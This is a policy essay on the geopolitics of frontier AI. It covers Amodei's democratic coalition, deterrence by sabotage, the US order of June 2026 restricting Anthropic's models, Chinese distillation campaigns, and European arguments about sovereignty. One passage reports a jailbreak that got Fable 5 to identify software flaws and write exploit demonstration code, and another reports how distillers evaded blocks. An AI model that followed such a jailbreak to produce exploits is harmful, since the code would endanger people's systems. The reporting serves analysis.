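Licences and bans of that kind would need Beijing's agreement. Many American officials and AI executives do not expect to get it, and they would rather have democracies build the strongest AI first and keep it from their rivals for as long as they can.

Dario Amodei has made the most detailed public case for this view. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he imagined a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses. Its owner could assign 10 million each to military strategy, weapons research and intelligence, and still have most left for science and industry. He suggested that a country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. Like Aschenbrenner, he also fears that AI could make repression permanent.

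In October 2024 Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that he saw no strong reason to expect AI to naturally favour free societies. If it did, it would matter less who led. He thought AI would improve health almost automatically, but that it would probably also make propaganda and surveillance much more effective, so people who wanted it to favour democracy would have to fight for that.

Chinese research offers some evidence of what China would do with better models. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reviews dozens of Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 on copying the abilities of Western models. Some of the researchers had ties to the Chinese military, and some were developing the copies for surveillance, public security and cyber operations. The papers show what researchers are trying to build, which may differ from what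 the army or police already use, though the foundation expects unpublished work to go further.

A rival might also gain power without having the best models. According to Sherwood News' *Anthropic really doesn’t want the US to help China with AI*, Anthropic argues that China could gain an advantage by getting the world to adopt cheap, subsidised AI. Chhabra (2025), who had moved from the White House staff to Anthropic, told a Senate committee that Beijing wants the rest of the world to depend on China without depending on anyone itself. Some Europeans now have a similar worry about Washington.

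### Amodei's coalition, step by step

Amodei called the 2024 version of the plan an "entente strategy". A group of democracies first secures its supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them. It then builds larger AI systems quickly, while blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to the same equipment. The coalition uses the resulting clear lead, perhaps only temporary, to gain military superiority through AI and to offer AI's benefits to any country that will support its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries accept, the remaining adversaries become isolated, until they too are better off giving up the contest in return for the benefits. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the position they held when the Soviet Union collapsed and left them without a serious rival.

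He compared the offer of benefits to Atoms for Peace, the programme under which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology from the 1950s. The comparison is less encouraging than he intended, because the plutonium for India's first nuclear test, in 1974, came from a Canadian-built reactor that used American heavy water. Civilian and military uses are even harder to separate in a general-purpose AI model than in a reactor.

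The final step is the most doubtful. A government that sees the coalition approaching permanent superiority has options other than accepting the bargain, and it has the most reason to use them before the coalition's lead is secure.

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark called the plan "fundamentally flawed" even for someone who cares only about American national security. If nobody knows how to control a system more capable than people, the country that builds one first gains nothing by winning. The left-wing American magazine *Current Affairs* objected to the plan's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and pointed out that Anthropic was supplying the US military. Tegmark's objection is more serious, because it applies even if the democracies are as good as Amodei hopes.

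### How Amodei revised the plan in 2026

By January 2026 Amodei was giving more weight to the danger from AI itself. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he doubted that human institutions were mature enough for the power they were about to receive. According to Semafor's summary of the essay, *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*, he wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid a catastrophe.

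The June essay added requirements for members. Under the 2024 proposal, a country would earn the benefits by supporting the coalition's strategy. Now members would also coordinate their safety rules. In Amodei's domestic proposal, these rules include outside testing of the largest models for the dangers of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties. They would share chips freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would also defend one another, jointly producing enough cyberdefences and drones and sharing intelligence gathered with AI. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and admit any country that met its standards, ideally including the whole world eventually.

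This is a form of collective defence that other countries can join. If every country joined, it would become something like collective security, but China could join only by changing how it governs. Until then, its laboratories would remain outside the testing rules. Ryan (2026) raises this objection in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, arguing that the governance of a global risk cannot stop at the coalition's border.

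Amodei's essay of 12 September, which asked the industry to pace its development, said that pacing the whole world would require cooperation with China. It also proposed measures to slow China down and "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted this passage, and the Chinese state newspaper's expert, Xiang Ligang, called the argument contradictory. Some readers outside China agreed. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser thought it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after calling it a "grave danger". Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accused Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War while denying it.

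On 6 December Amodei said the American industry should not pause alone but should join a global pause that included China. He put the chances of that at "very low" but said "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reports in *美만 AI 개발 멈춰선 안 돼"⋯앤트로픽, 中 포함 국제공조 강조* that Amodei said any pause would have to be verifiable. In the meantime, he argued, chip controls, action against copying and better security at laboratories could gain at least one or two years for work on safety. He also thought Beijing might choose to slow down because AI could threaten the Communist Party's rule.

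A government can press a rival and offer it talks at the same time. In 1979 NATO decided to station new nuclear missiles in Western Europe while offering to negotiate them away, and in 1987 the two superpowers agreed to scrap that whole class of missile. But NATO was offering to trade missiles for missiles. Amodei's coalition requires political reform from a government that wants to join, and Beijing is far less likely to accept that than a limit on how large a model it may train. A pause that included China would have to drop that condition, so Amodei's two projects would need to offer Beijing different terms.

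### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubt that rivals would let any country get so far ahead. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI when they published *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They think the major powers may soon be in a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

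Suppose American companies begin training a model that Chinese leaders expect to become superintelligent. If the project succeeds, the United States could dominate China. If the developers lose control of the model, China could suffer along with everyone else. Beijing has a reason to stop the project in either case. Its spies can find out about the work, its hackers can corrupt the training or damage the power supply, and as a last resort its missiles can hit the data centre, which is large and cannot move. Washington can do the same to a Chinese project. Since each government knows this, neither makes an open bid for dominance.

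Hendrycks and his co-authors say they are describing incentives that already exist, not recommending attacks. They want governments to make the situation more stable, for instance by agreeing on how they would respond to a threatening project and by building data centres far from cities. They also want states to keep dangerous chips and models away from terrorists and to make more of their own chips and drones, which are positions close to Amodei's.

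Amodei wants democracies to have a lead large enough to set the terms, while proponents of deterrence by sabotage expect that pursuing such a lead would provoke sabotage. The two plans also conflict over security. Amodei wants companies to protect their models against state hackers, but deterrence by sabotage works only while those hackers can still get in.

The philosophical paper *Against racing to AGI: Cooperation, deterrence, and catastrophic risks* (2025) grants that mutual deterrence has an advantage over a race, because it slows both sides down. But if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the only deterrent left would be the threat of missile strikes, and a crisis could then turn into a war. Even successful deterrence would probably slow AI down without stopping it.

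Two earlier attacks support the last point. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Saddam Hussein responded with a larger, secret nuclear programme. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran installed more of them. Both attacks also had a clear target, whereas an AI company trains many models, each somewhat better than the one before. A foreign government could easily sabotage an ordinary product or miss the training run that mattered. Nuclear deterrence was simpler in this respect because the destruction of a city would have been obvious.

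The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, prefers inspection to threats. Its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led jointly by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. They accept that the two governments do not trust each other, so they make verification central to the plan. Amodei's coalition begins with countries that already trust each other, which makes it much easier to start but leaves out China, the main rival.

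### What the allies have said and agreed

Western intelligence agencies have taken up the idea of shared defence, but without saying much about China. On 22 June 2026, six senior officials from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which form the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, signed the Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They expected frontier AI to transform both attack and defence in cyberspace and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months." They told company boards to install security updates faster, replace unsupported systems, limit access and rehearse for break-ins, but conceded that none of this was new.

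The Five Eyes officials named no hostile state and cited no secret intelligence. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* reports that they expected hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Fable 5 to be broadly available within the year, despite companies' efforts to restrict them. If they are right, denying models to rivals delays the danger only briefly, and the warning supports shared defences much better than it supports a race. The Five Eyes are a closed group of allies that practise collective defence, and the officials called their exchange of information critical to "our collective security". They urged organisations to defend themselves with AI ten days after Washington had cut foreigners off from two of the strongest models.

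NATO's leaders agreed very little on AI at their summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. *The Ankara Summit Declaration* mentions AI once, in a sentence about military equipment, where the allies say they are developing a shared "warfighting cloud" and "adopting powerful AI models". The leaders named Russia, terrorism and Iran among their concerns, but did not mention China or describe AI as a threat. The summit's main decisions, listed in NATO (2026), include a package to help new technology spread through the alliance and more than $40 billion over five years for defences against drones, but no separate agreement on AI. The allies did not promise in Ankara to share frontier models or to keep chips from anyone, so the mutual defence in Amodei's essay remains a proposal.

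The United States came closer to Amodei's programme on 8 September, when three security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. Developers routinely use distillation legitimately, for example to make a small, cheap version of their own large model. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying.

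According to the agencies, the six companies collected billions of tokens (the fragments of words that models process) from American models. They hid their locations by sending requests through resellers known as "transfer stations", shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another route when an American company blocked one. Copying a finished model's abilities partly gets around chip controls, because a company that does so needs less computing power to develop its own model.

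Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed hard for the investigation. In February Anthropic had accused three of the companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Both American companies have a commercial interest in stopping cheap competitors, though that does not make Anthropic's figures wrong. China criticized the agencies' claims the next day, according to the Associated Press (2026).

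The agencies went further and called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, which is harder to establish. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, notes that outsiders can't easily measure how much ability a model gains this way. The advisory's dates also conflict. The agencies say that DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models on American ones between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of sources includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1's release in January. DeepSeek kept updating V3 through that year, so the mistake may only be in the dates, but it is a poor sign in a document meant to persuade other governments.

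The warning was partly meant to persuade allies. The agencies asked for a response that included "allied nations", and TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reported that a State Department cable spread the same warning abroad. Helping could also harm allies. The agencies advise American companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so a bank in Warsaw that sent an unusual number of requests might get worse answers without knowing why. The policy researcher Helen Toner told the Senate that companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use (Toner 2026).

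### Chip controls need allies

Amodei attributes much of the United States' lead in AI to its controls on chips and chipmaking machines. Quartz (2026) reported in July that he considered chip restrictions the most direct way to keep rival states from building more powerful AI. In the June essay, he wanted other democracies to adopt matching controls. He also praised two bills before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a good first step.

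The United States cannot limit China's chipmaking alone, because some of the essential machines come from the Netherlands and Japan. The Dutch government has never licensed ASML to sell its most advanced machines to China. In 2023, under American pressure, it restricted some older ones as well, and Japan introduced similar controls. This part of the coalition already works, and China's shortage of advanced chips suggests that the controls have had an effect.

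The United States relaxed its own rules on selling Nvidia's chips to China in late 2025, so a Dutch minister can reasonably ask why ASML should give up sales there while Nvidia gains them. An alliance policy on chips has to bind the United States too. At present, an American president can loosen the controls without asking the allies who bear part of the cost.

### Does a lead buy time for safety?

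The case for a lead holds only if the lead is long enough to allow a pause, as Aschenbrenner argued, and the company or government that has it is willing to use up some of it by pausing.

Raschka estimates the American lead at about three months between public models, a twelfth of the three years in Amodei's comparison with medieval swordsmen. Computing power could matter more as AI does more of the research, which would favour the side with better chips. Still, Amodei's figure of one or two years is a forecast of what his measures would achieve, and it depends partly on how much Chinese companies owe to distillation. Blocking distillation could open a wide gap if it accounts for most of their progress, but would gain much less if they mainly rely on good engineers and enough chips.

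There is a little evidence that a leading company will use some of its lead time. 정 reports that Anthropic recently postponed the training of a model by at least six weeks and introduced a 14-day wait after it develops a next-generation model. Together these delays add up to at least eight weeks, more than half of a three-month lead. But a lead over China does not protect Anthropic from its closest competitors, OpenAI and Google, which are also in the United States. Only the US government could make all three slow down together. It last had a comparable advantage from 1945 to 1949, when no other country had atomic bombs, and in that time it made one proposal for international control and built more bombs.

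An American lead also does not guarantee a lead for democracies as a whole. Amodei published the June essay on 11 June, one day before Washington ordered the suspension of foreigners' access to Anthropic's best models, as Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) pointed out. At the G7 summit days later, Amodei asked the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter", and Sam Altman said that every country in the room should have AI tools for cyberdefence, according to AI Directory. Neither could promise such access, because the decision belonged to the American president, who was also at the summit.

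The allies disagree about more than access. DCU's *Don't Look Back in Ankara* recounts that at the NATO summit in July, Donald Trump called Spain a "terrible partner" and repeated that the United States should control Greenland, which belongs to the Kingdom of Denmark. A Danish government has little reason to treat American military superiority as its own. Amodei's conditions for membership are meant to keep the coalition's power with decent governments, but he describes no procedure for judging whether a founding member still meets them. Expelling the United States would leave the other members with almost no frontier AI.

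## The view that Europe's main danger is dependence on foreign AI

The June 2026 order to Anthropic kept Europeans from using Fable 5 for eighteen days, and many of them concluded that dependence on foreign AI is Europe's main danger. On this view, advanced AI can harm Europe wherever it is built, Europe builds very little of it, and an allied government can withhold the models Europeans would need to defend themselves.

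### The order of 12 June and how it ended

Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of approved partners could use it, to find and repair weaknesses in software. Three days later Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut out Americans too because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

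Lutnick cited a 2018 law on emerging technologies and a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Nobody had used that rule before to restrict every foreigner, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Commerce Department had also told companies for years that letting foreigners use software over the internet does not count as exporting it. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the order and that none needed to. A European diplomat with good contacts in the State Department might therefore have had no warning.

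Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The jailbreak that worried officials came from Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in that result, and the government may have feared that the same method would get something more dangerous out of Fable 5. But if the test was sound, the order withheld only what a foreign spy could already have got from a Chinese model.

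Fortune (2026) suggested that the order may have had less to do with foreign users than with Anthropic, which Donald Trump had called an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company". That would be little comfort to Europeans, who would have lost access because of a domestic American quarrel.

The restrictions ended in two steps. According to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026), Lutnick allowed Anthropic on 26 June to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", and the first to get it back were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide the next day. As quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), the "alignment" Lutnick announced was "across the US Government", which may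 mean only that the agencies agreed with one another.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It had also promised the US government, but not the EU, earlier access to its most capable new models, staff to help with testing and a share of its computing power.

Americans lost Fable 5 for exactly as long as Europeans did. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, however, received Mythos 5 only in September, as the Commission confirmed in The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). That was three months after the first selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that the agency did not yet have access to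 the newer version 5.1. OpenAI had been quicker to give the agency access, and ENISA already had GPT-6 Astra. The lasting gap was in access to Mythos, the tool best suited to defending hospitals and power grids. Anthropic was partly responsible for that gap because it had restricted Mythos before the government stepped in.

The Commission's first response was mild, with its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, calling powerful AI a "shared challenge" and saying that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to Bertuzzi's *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). The next day Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said Europe was "not a security risk" and that the dispute showed its need for technological sovereignty, meaning the ability to obtain and use critical technology without another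 state's permission. The EU is far from that goal. By its own estimate, non-EU companies supply more than 80 per cent of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026).

### Four accounts of what Europe lacks

The best-known version of the argument is a work of fiction. Juijn, van Baarsen, Dada and colleagues (2026) published *Europe 2031*, a five-year scenario of the EU's decline, on 11 June, the day before Lutnick's letter. It uses real events up to that month and invents the rest. In the story, a freely downloadable model as capable as Mythos sets off a wave of ransomware attacks in 2027. The public bodies that switched early to European AI have the weakest defences and pay the ransoms. In 2029 the United States rations the use of frontier AI by country and puts most of Europe in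 the second tier. In the last episode, Washington demands control of ASML and threatens to cut off Europe's computing power if it refuses. Schaefer (2026) retells this episode in *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive*.

The scenario argues that Europe lacks leverage. It rejects sovereignty if that means settling for weaker European products, and calls for Europe to become so useful to others that they could not cut it off without serious harm to themselves. This conflicts with part of the Commission's programme, which would favour European companies in the most sensitive public contracts for cloud computing and AI.

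*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) describes the problem as a lack of guaranteed access to frontier AI. Europe could get that access by building its own models or by securing foreign ones. The paper covers both options but concentrates on foreign models, because a successful European project would be extremely expensive.

After June it is hard to say who could give such a guarantee. A contract with Anthropic would have given no protection against Lutnick's letter, and the US government could break a promise if it changed its mind or a new president took office. Europe could rely on a guarantee only to the extent that it could respond if the other side broke it, so the strategy needs the leverage that *Europe 2031* is about.

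RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, make a broader case in their joint report *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, which calls for a preparedness plan. *RAND Europe's Response to the EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (Shamir and Negele, 2025) advises the EU to pursue "strategic indispensability" instead of trying to be sovereign at every level, from chips to applications. CFG's *AI preparedness* proposes measures that would help however AI develops, such as a single European capital market, near-industry salaries for AI experts in government, and special zones where companies could get data centre permits quickly. The salaries are the cheapest of these measures and may be the most urgent, because ministries need people who can evaluate AI models in order to choose the right ones.

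The fourth account comes from ICDS (2026), a defence institute in Tallinn. Its November brief argues that European NATO members must be able to use military AI without the United States, including the advanced models that would coordinate operations on land, at sea, in the air and in cyberspace. The evidence is mainly government policy. NATO members had agreed on principles for using AI responsibly, and Europeans assumed that the weapons they bought from America would follow them. The second Trump administration then prioritised speed and dropped many of the concerns behind those principles. A European army could therefore still have access to American AI but find that the systems behaved in ways its own government had ruled out. NATO's leaders did not resolve this problem at their July summit in Ankara.

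ICDS wants "an entire European AI ecosystem", which is close to what the September strategy rejects as too expensive. The two proposals don't strictly conflict, because the strategy leaves out military AI. But a model good enough to run a military campaign would probably be near the frontier in other respects too, so a government that followed ICDS's advice would end up paying for the project the strategy rejects. The military argument for paying is stronger than the commercial one, because an army that loses access to a model during a war could be defeated, whereas a firm that loses access for eighteen days loses money.

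### How good the evidence is

The most detailed numbers are those used for the fictional scenario. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026) estimates that Europe has about 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, the computing power used to train and run models, measured by the electrical capacity of data centres in gigawatts (GW). Based on public announcements of AI data centres of at least 10 megawatts, it projects that Europe will have about 2 GW at the end of 2026 and almost 21 GW in 2031. It expects the world total to grow from about 30 GW to about 370 GW over roughly the same period, so Europe's share would rise briefly to 8 per cent in 2028 and then fall back to just above 5 per cent.

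According to the paper, companies may never build some of the announced sites, and its list may miss others. "Europe" here includes Norway, which has much of the current capacity, and Britain, so the EU's share must be smaller.

The four accounts agree partly because they come from a small group of people who know each other's work. CFG uses the same 5 per cent figure. Maximilian Negele co-wrote RAND Europe's advice, and says in Tech Policy Press' *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?* that he left a job leading RAND's research on European frontier AI partly to work on *Europe 2031*.

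A forecast of data centres also does not show whether they bring political influence. The authors assume that foreign governments "will think twice" about cutting off a continent with a meaningful share of the world's compute. This is plausible if American companies come to need European sites to serve their American customers, because a European government could then threaten to cut the power. It is much less plausible if the sites mainly serve Europeans, because Washington could then withhold the models and leave the data centres with little to run.

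The June order supports the scenario in one respect. The scenario's warning that Washington would choose which "trusted partners" got new models first came two weeks before Lutnick used the same phrase. But the actual restriction also hit Americans, and its cost to an American company was one reason to end it quickly. Those eighteen days don't show whether the United States will ration AI by country in 2029.

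Several critics complain that the story form hides such gaps. *Europe 2031: A Response, and Call for Open-Ended Inquiry* (Weiler, 2026) asks for the scenario's implicit assumptions to be stated. *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast* (Frederike) argues that Europe can go wrong by dismissing a real danger or by committing resources to one that never arrives, and that the scenario shows only the first error. This omission is serious because the proposed remedy is investment on a scale Europe has not attempted in peacetime. If AI progress slowed, or if cheap models proved good enough, Europe could be left with tens of gigawatts of ageing chips and the debt it took on to buy them.

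### What EU institutions have done

The European Commission adopted its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 7 July, a week after the controls ended. The plan describes access to frontier AI as a matter of sovereignty as well as security, because access often depends on "non-transparent, foreign-led processes". It also predicts that open models will narrow the gap, which will help both European defenders and criminals.

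Most of the practical measures concern access and testing. By the end of 2026 the Commission and ENISA are to write a blueprint setting out which European organisations should get models with advanced cyber abilities, and on what security conditions. The blueprint should include emergency measures in case a company "or a third-country authority" withdraws access, the closest the Commission comes to naming Washington. It creates no new obligations for the companies, so Anthropic or OpenAI could still refuse access to organisations that meet the criteria. The Commission will also look into buying access jointly with member states, which could secure better terms but could not have overcome an export ban.

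ENISA and the Commission's research centre are to open a secure testing platform, also by the end of the year, where hospitals or electricity companies can test AI tools on simulated copies of their systems. Participants must arrange their own access to the models and pay their own costs, so the platform helps only those who can already get access.

The plan for an independent European centre to evaluate models matters more in the long run. Most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU, and the Commission wants some of that expertise within the EU. The Commission expects to support the new capacity in 2027, when several more generations of models will probably have been released and replaced.

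EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said there that Europe planned seven AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres, for about €30 billion. She put the cost of the wider goal of technological sovereignty at €500 billion or more, according to Xinhua's "EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team" (November 2026). At the end of the month, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15 per cent by 2030, EUbusiness reported in "Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy" (November 2026).

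*Europe 2031* uses the same 15 per cent figure, but for 2031, and expects most of the extra capacity to arrive only in the final two years because large data centres take so long to build. On its forecast of the world total, 15 per cent would be about 56 GW, which is 35 GW more than Europe is on course to have.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50 to 60 billion. At that price, the €30 billion for gigafactories would buy well under one gigawatt. Even the full €500 billion, if all spent on data centres, would buy perhaps a third of the missing 35 gigawatts. Private companies would have to pay for most of the rest, and those that could afford it are mainly American. The €500 billion is also von der Leyen's figure for what Europe needs, not what its governments have agreed to spend.

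### Caudron's case for leaving the race

The Belgian author Jo Caudron thinks the race to build the most powerful AI models is the wrong thing for Europe to spend money on. *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, Caudron's response to *Europe 2031*, proposes that Europe leave that race and work over the long term towards the best use of AI in companies and public services.

His first argument is that most users don't need a frontier model. He compares such a model to a Ferrari, which would not help someone reorganising transport in Paris, where cargo bikes, minibuses and good trams would do more. Most people who use AI at work want it to summarise a document or answer a customer, and last year's model does that well. Companies can also run open-weight models on their own machines, where no foreign government can switch them off.

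The second argument is that the scenario's own plan for new data centres would make Europe more dependent with every euro spent, if Europe fills them with Nvidia chips and rents American models to run on them. The scenario proposes keeping the infrastructure under European jurisdiction, with guaranteed access. Caudron replies that nobody can guarantee this, because American companies remain subject to American law wherever their servers are.

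He also dismisses the fear behind the race, arguing that no superpower could use AI as a military or economic weapon against others without bringing down the whole world order and itself.

That last argument is the weakest. It may hold for an all-out attack, but Lutnick's letter was a much smaller act and did not upset the world order. A state can pressure an ally by delaying its access to a model for a few months or by giving favored countries access first. A state has little to lose from such measures, so they are more likely than anything catastrophic.

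The Ferrari comparison works for office tasks but not where Europe has an opponent. A city's transport planner isn't competing with anyone, but a hospital's security team is competing with attackers. If criminals or a hostile state have a model that finds flaws last year's model misses, the hospital needs one at least as good before they attack. That is why the Commission negotiated over Mythos. The Europe 2031 scenario would also imply that Europe cannot pursue any of Caudron's social aims without power of its own, because it "must preserve its agency before it can do anything else" (quoted in Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*).

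Even in security, though, some evidence supports Caudron. Hugging Face had to turn to a Chinese open model in July, and Kimi K2.7 had the capability that alarmed the Commerce Department in Fable 5. Most defenders can tolerate being three months behind the best closed models, especially since many have not yet installed last year's security updates. But the best open models are Chinese, and their makers could decide not to release the next ones. By relying on them, Europe would still depend on suppliers it cannot control.

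Caudron is right about jurisdiction, and the scenario does not fully answer the objection. The best reply is that dependence can be mutual. American companies short of electricity and building sites would also lose if a quarrel closed their European data centres, much as American and Asian chipmakers would suffer without ASML. That would make Washington more careful, but it is far from a guarantee.

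Europe could combine the two positions by using open or older models for most work, as Caudron wants, and reserving its money and bargaining power for the few uses where the newest model matters. *Europe 2031* already moves in that direction by recommending robotics and industrial AI over language models, on the grounds that Europe may no longer be able to compete in the latter. The two sides mainly disagree over how much compute Europe needs, which may vary by country. A useful critique published by the National University of Singapore faults *Europe 2031* for imagining the EU mainly as France, Germany and the Commission, when its 27 members differ in what they can do and what others need from them. The Netherlands, for example, already has leverage through ASML, so it may gain less from a giant data centre than a country with cheap electricity and no chip industry.

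### Does sovereignty help or hurt joint oversight?

Dependence on foreign AI companies can make them harder to regulate. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for the most advanced models. It can fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover and ask them to withdraw a model from the European market. For the next five weeks it was regulating Anthropic while waiting for the company to let ENISA use Mythos. There is no sign that the Commission went easy on Anthropic, but it had an obvious reason to. Its strongest sanction, withdrawal, would also cut Europeans off from a frontier model, as Lutnick did in June.

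Better alternatives would make that threat more credible. European testers would also help, because the September Call, which the Commission signed, depends on independent evaluators. If all the capable evaluators work in the United States or Britain, the EU has to trust their findings without checking them, and so do the countries that look to the EU for a second opinion. Testing capacity is a form of sovereignty that allies have little reason to resent, because they can all use one government's findings.

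Some kinds of dependence on foreign AI are more divisive than others. When the order came in June, Downing Street asked the White House to exempt Britain and was told there was "zero chance", while Brussels opened its own talks, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The two did not seek a joint response. If Washington had granted the exemption, Britain would have had much less reason to support the rest of Europe. Selective access would therefore split the allies effectively, whether or not anyone intended it.

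Preferences for European suppliers have a similar drawback, because they offer nothing to companies in Canada, Japan or South Korea, the countries that *Europe 2031* wants as partners. *Dependence Day?* (2026), published by the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, three days after the order, called the cut-off a step towards making such measures normal. The council's full note, *Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, argued that rival ideas of digital sovereignty were now clashing, and that the American version, in which the state asserts control over its companies' models, closely resembled the Chinese one. If Europe copies the American version, one more government will treat its best models as national property, and foreign inspectors will have a harder time getting in.

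A European frontier laboratory would give the EU first-hand knowledge of frontier AI and a stronger claim to a seat at any negotiation. But it would also add a competitor to a race that Bengio and others already consider too fast, and European ministers would find it harder to support a limit that stopped their own laboratory just as it was catching up.

*Europe 2031* expresses hope that a coalition of middle powers could use its joint leverage to secure access to frontier AI or demand safer models, and could even mediate between Washington and Beijing. Those aims may conflict, because the United States opposes a global regulator and could offer reliable access to allies who stop asking for one. That offer would tempt a government that sees dependence as its main danger, but a government that fears the technology itself would have to refuse it.

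## The view that control should stay with national governments and companies

The US government is the main opponent of a global AI regulator. Its officials argue that AI matters too much to national security for an international body to control it, and, often in the same speech, that the danger is exaggerated, perhaps by companies that profit from the alarm. A person can believe either argument without the other. Someone who thinks AI could kill millions may still trust Washington more than the UN to prevent it. But anyone who thinks the fear is baseless sees no need for a safety regulator, national or international.

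### What American officials have said

At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", and that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for their armies, surveillance and propaganda. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes both warnings. Vance also advised the audience to ask whether safety rules requested by a large established company would help the public or the company. The United States then declined to sign the summit's joint statement.

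According to the United Nations summary, the American delegate to the Security Council argued in September 2025 that broad overregulation encourages centralisation and makes AI more likely to serve "tyranny and conquest". The reasoning seems to be that if one authority decides who may build AI, whoever takes over that authority controls the technology. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei also fear concentrated power, but they want international rules to prevent it.

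At the Delhi summit in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, rejected global governance of AI and offered allies "real AI sovereignty" instead, which American exports would help them achieve (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Four months later, the order to Anthropic showed those countries that Washington could withdraw such exports.

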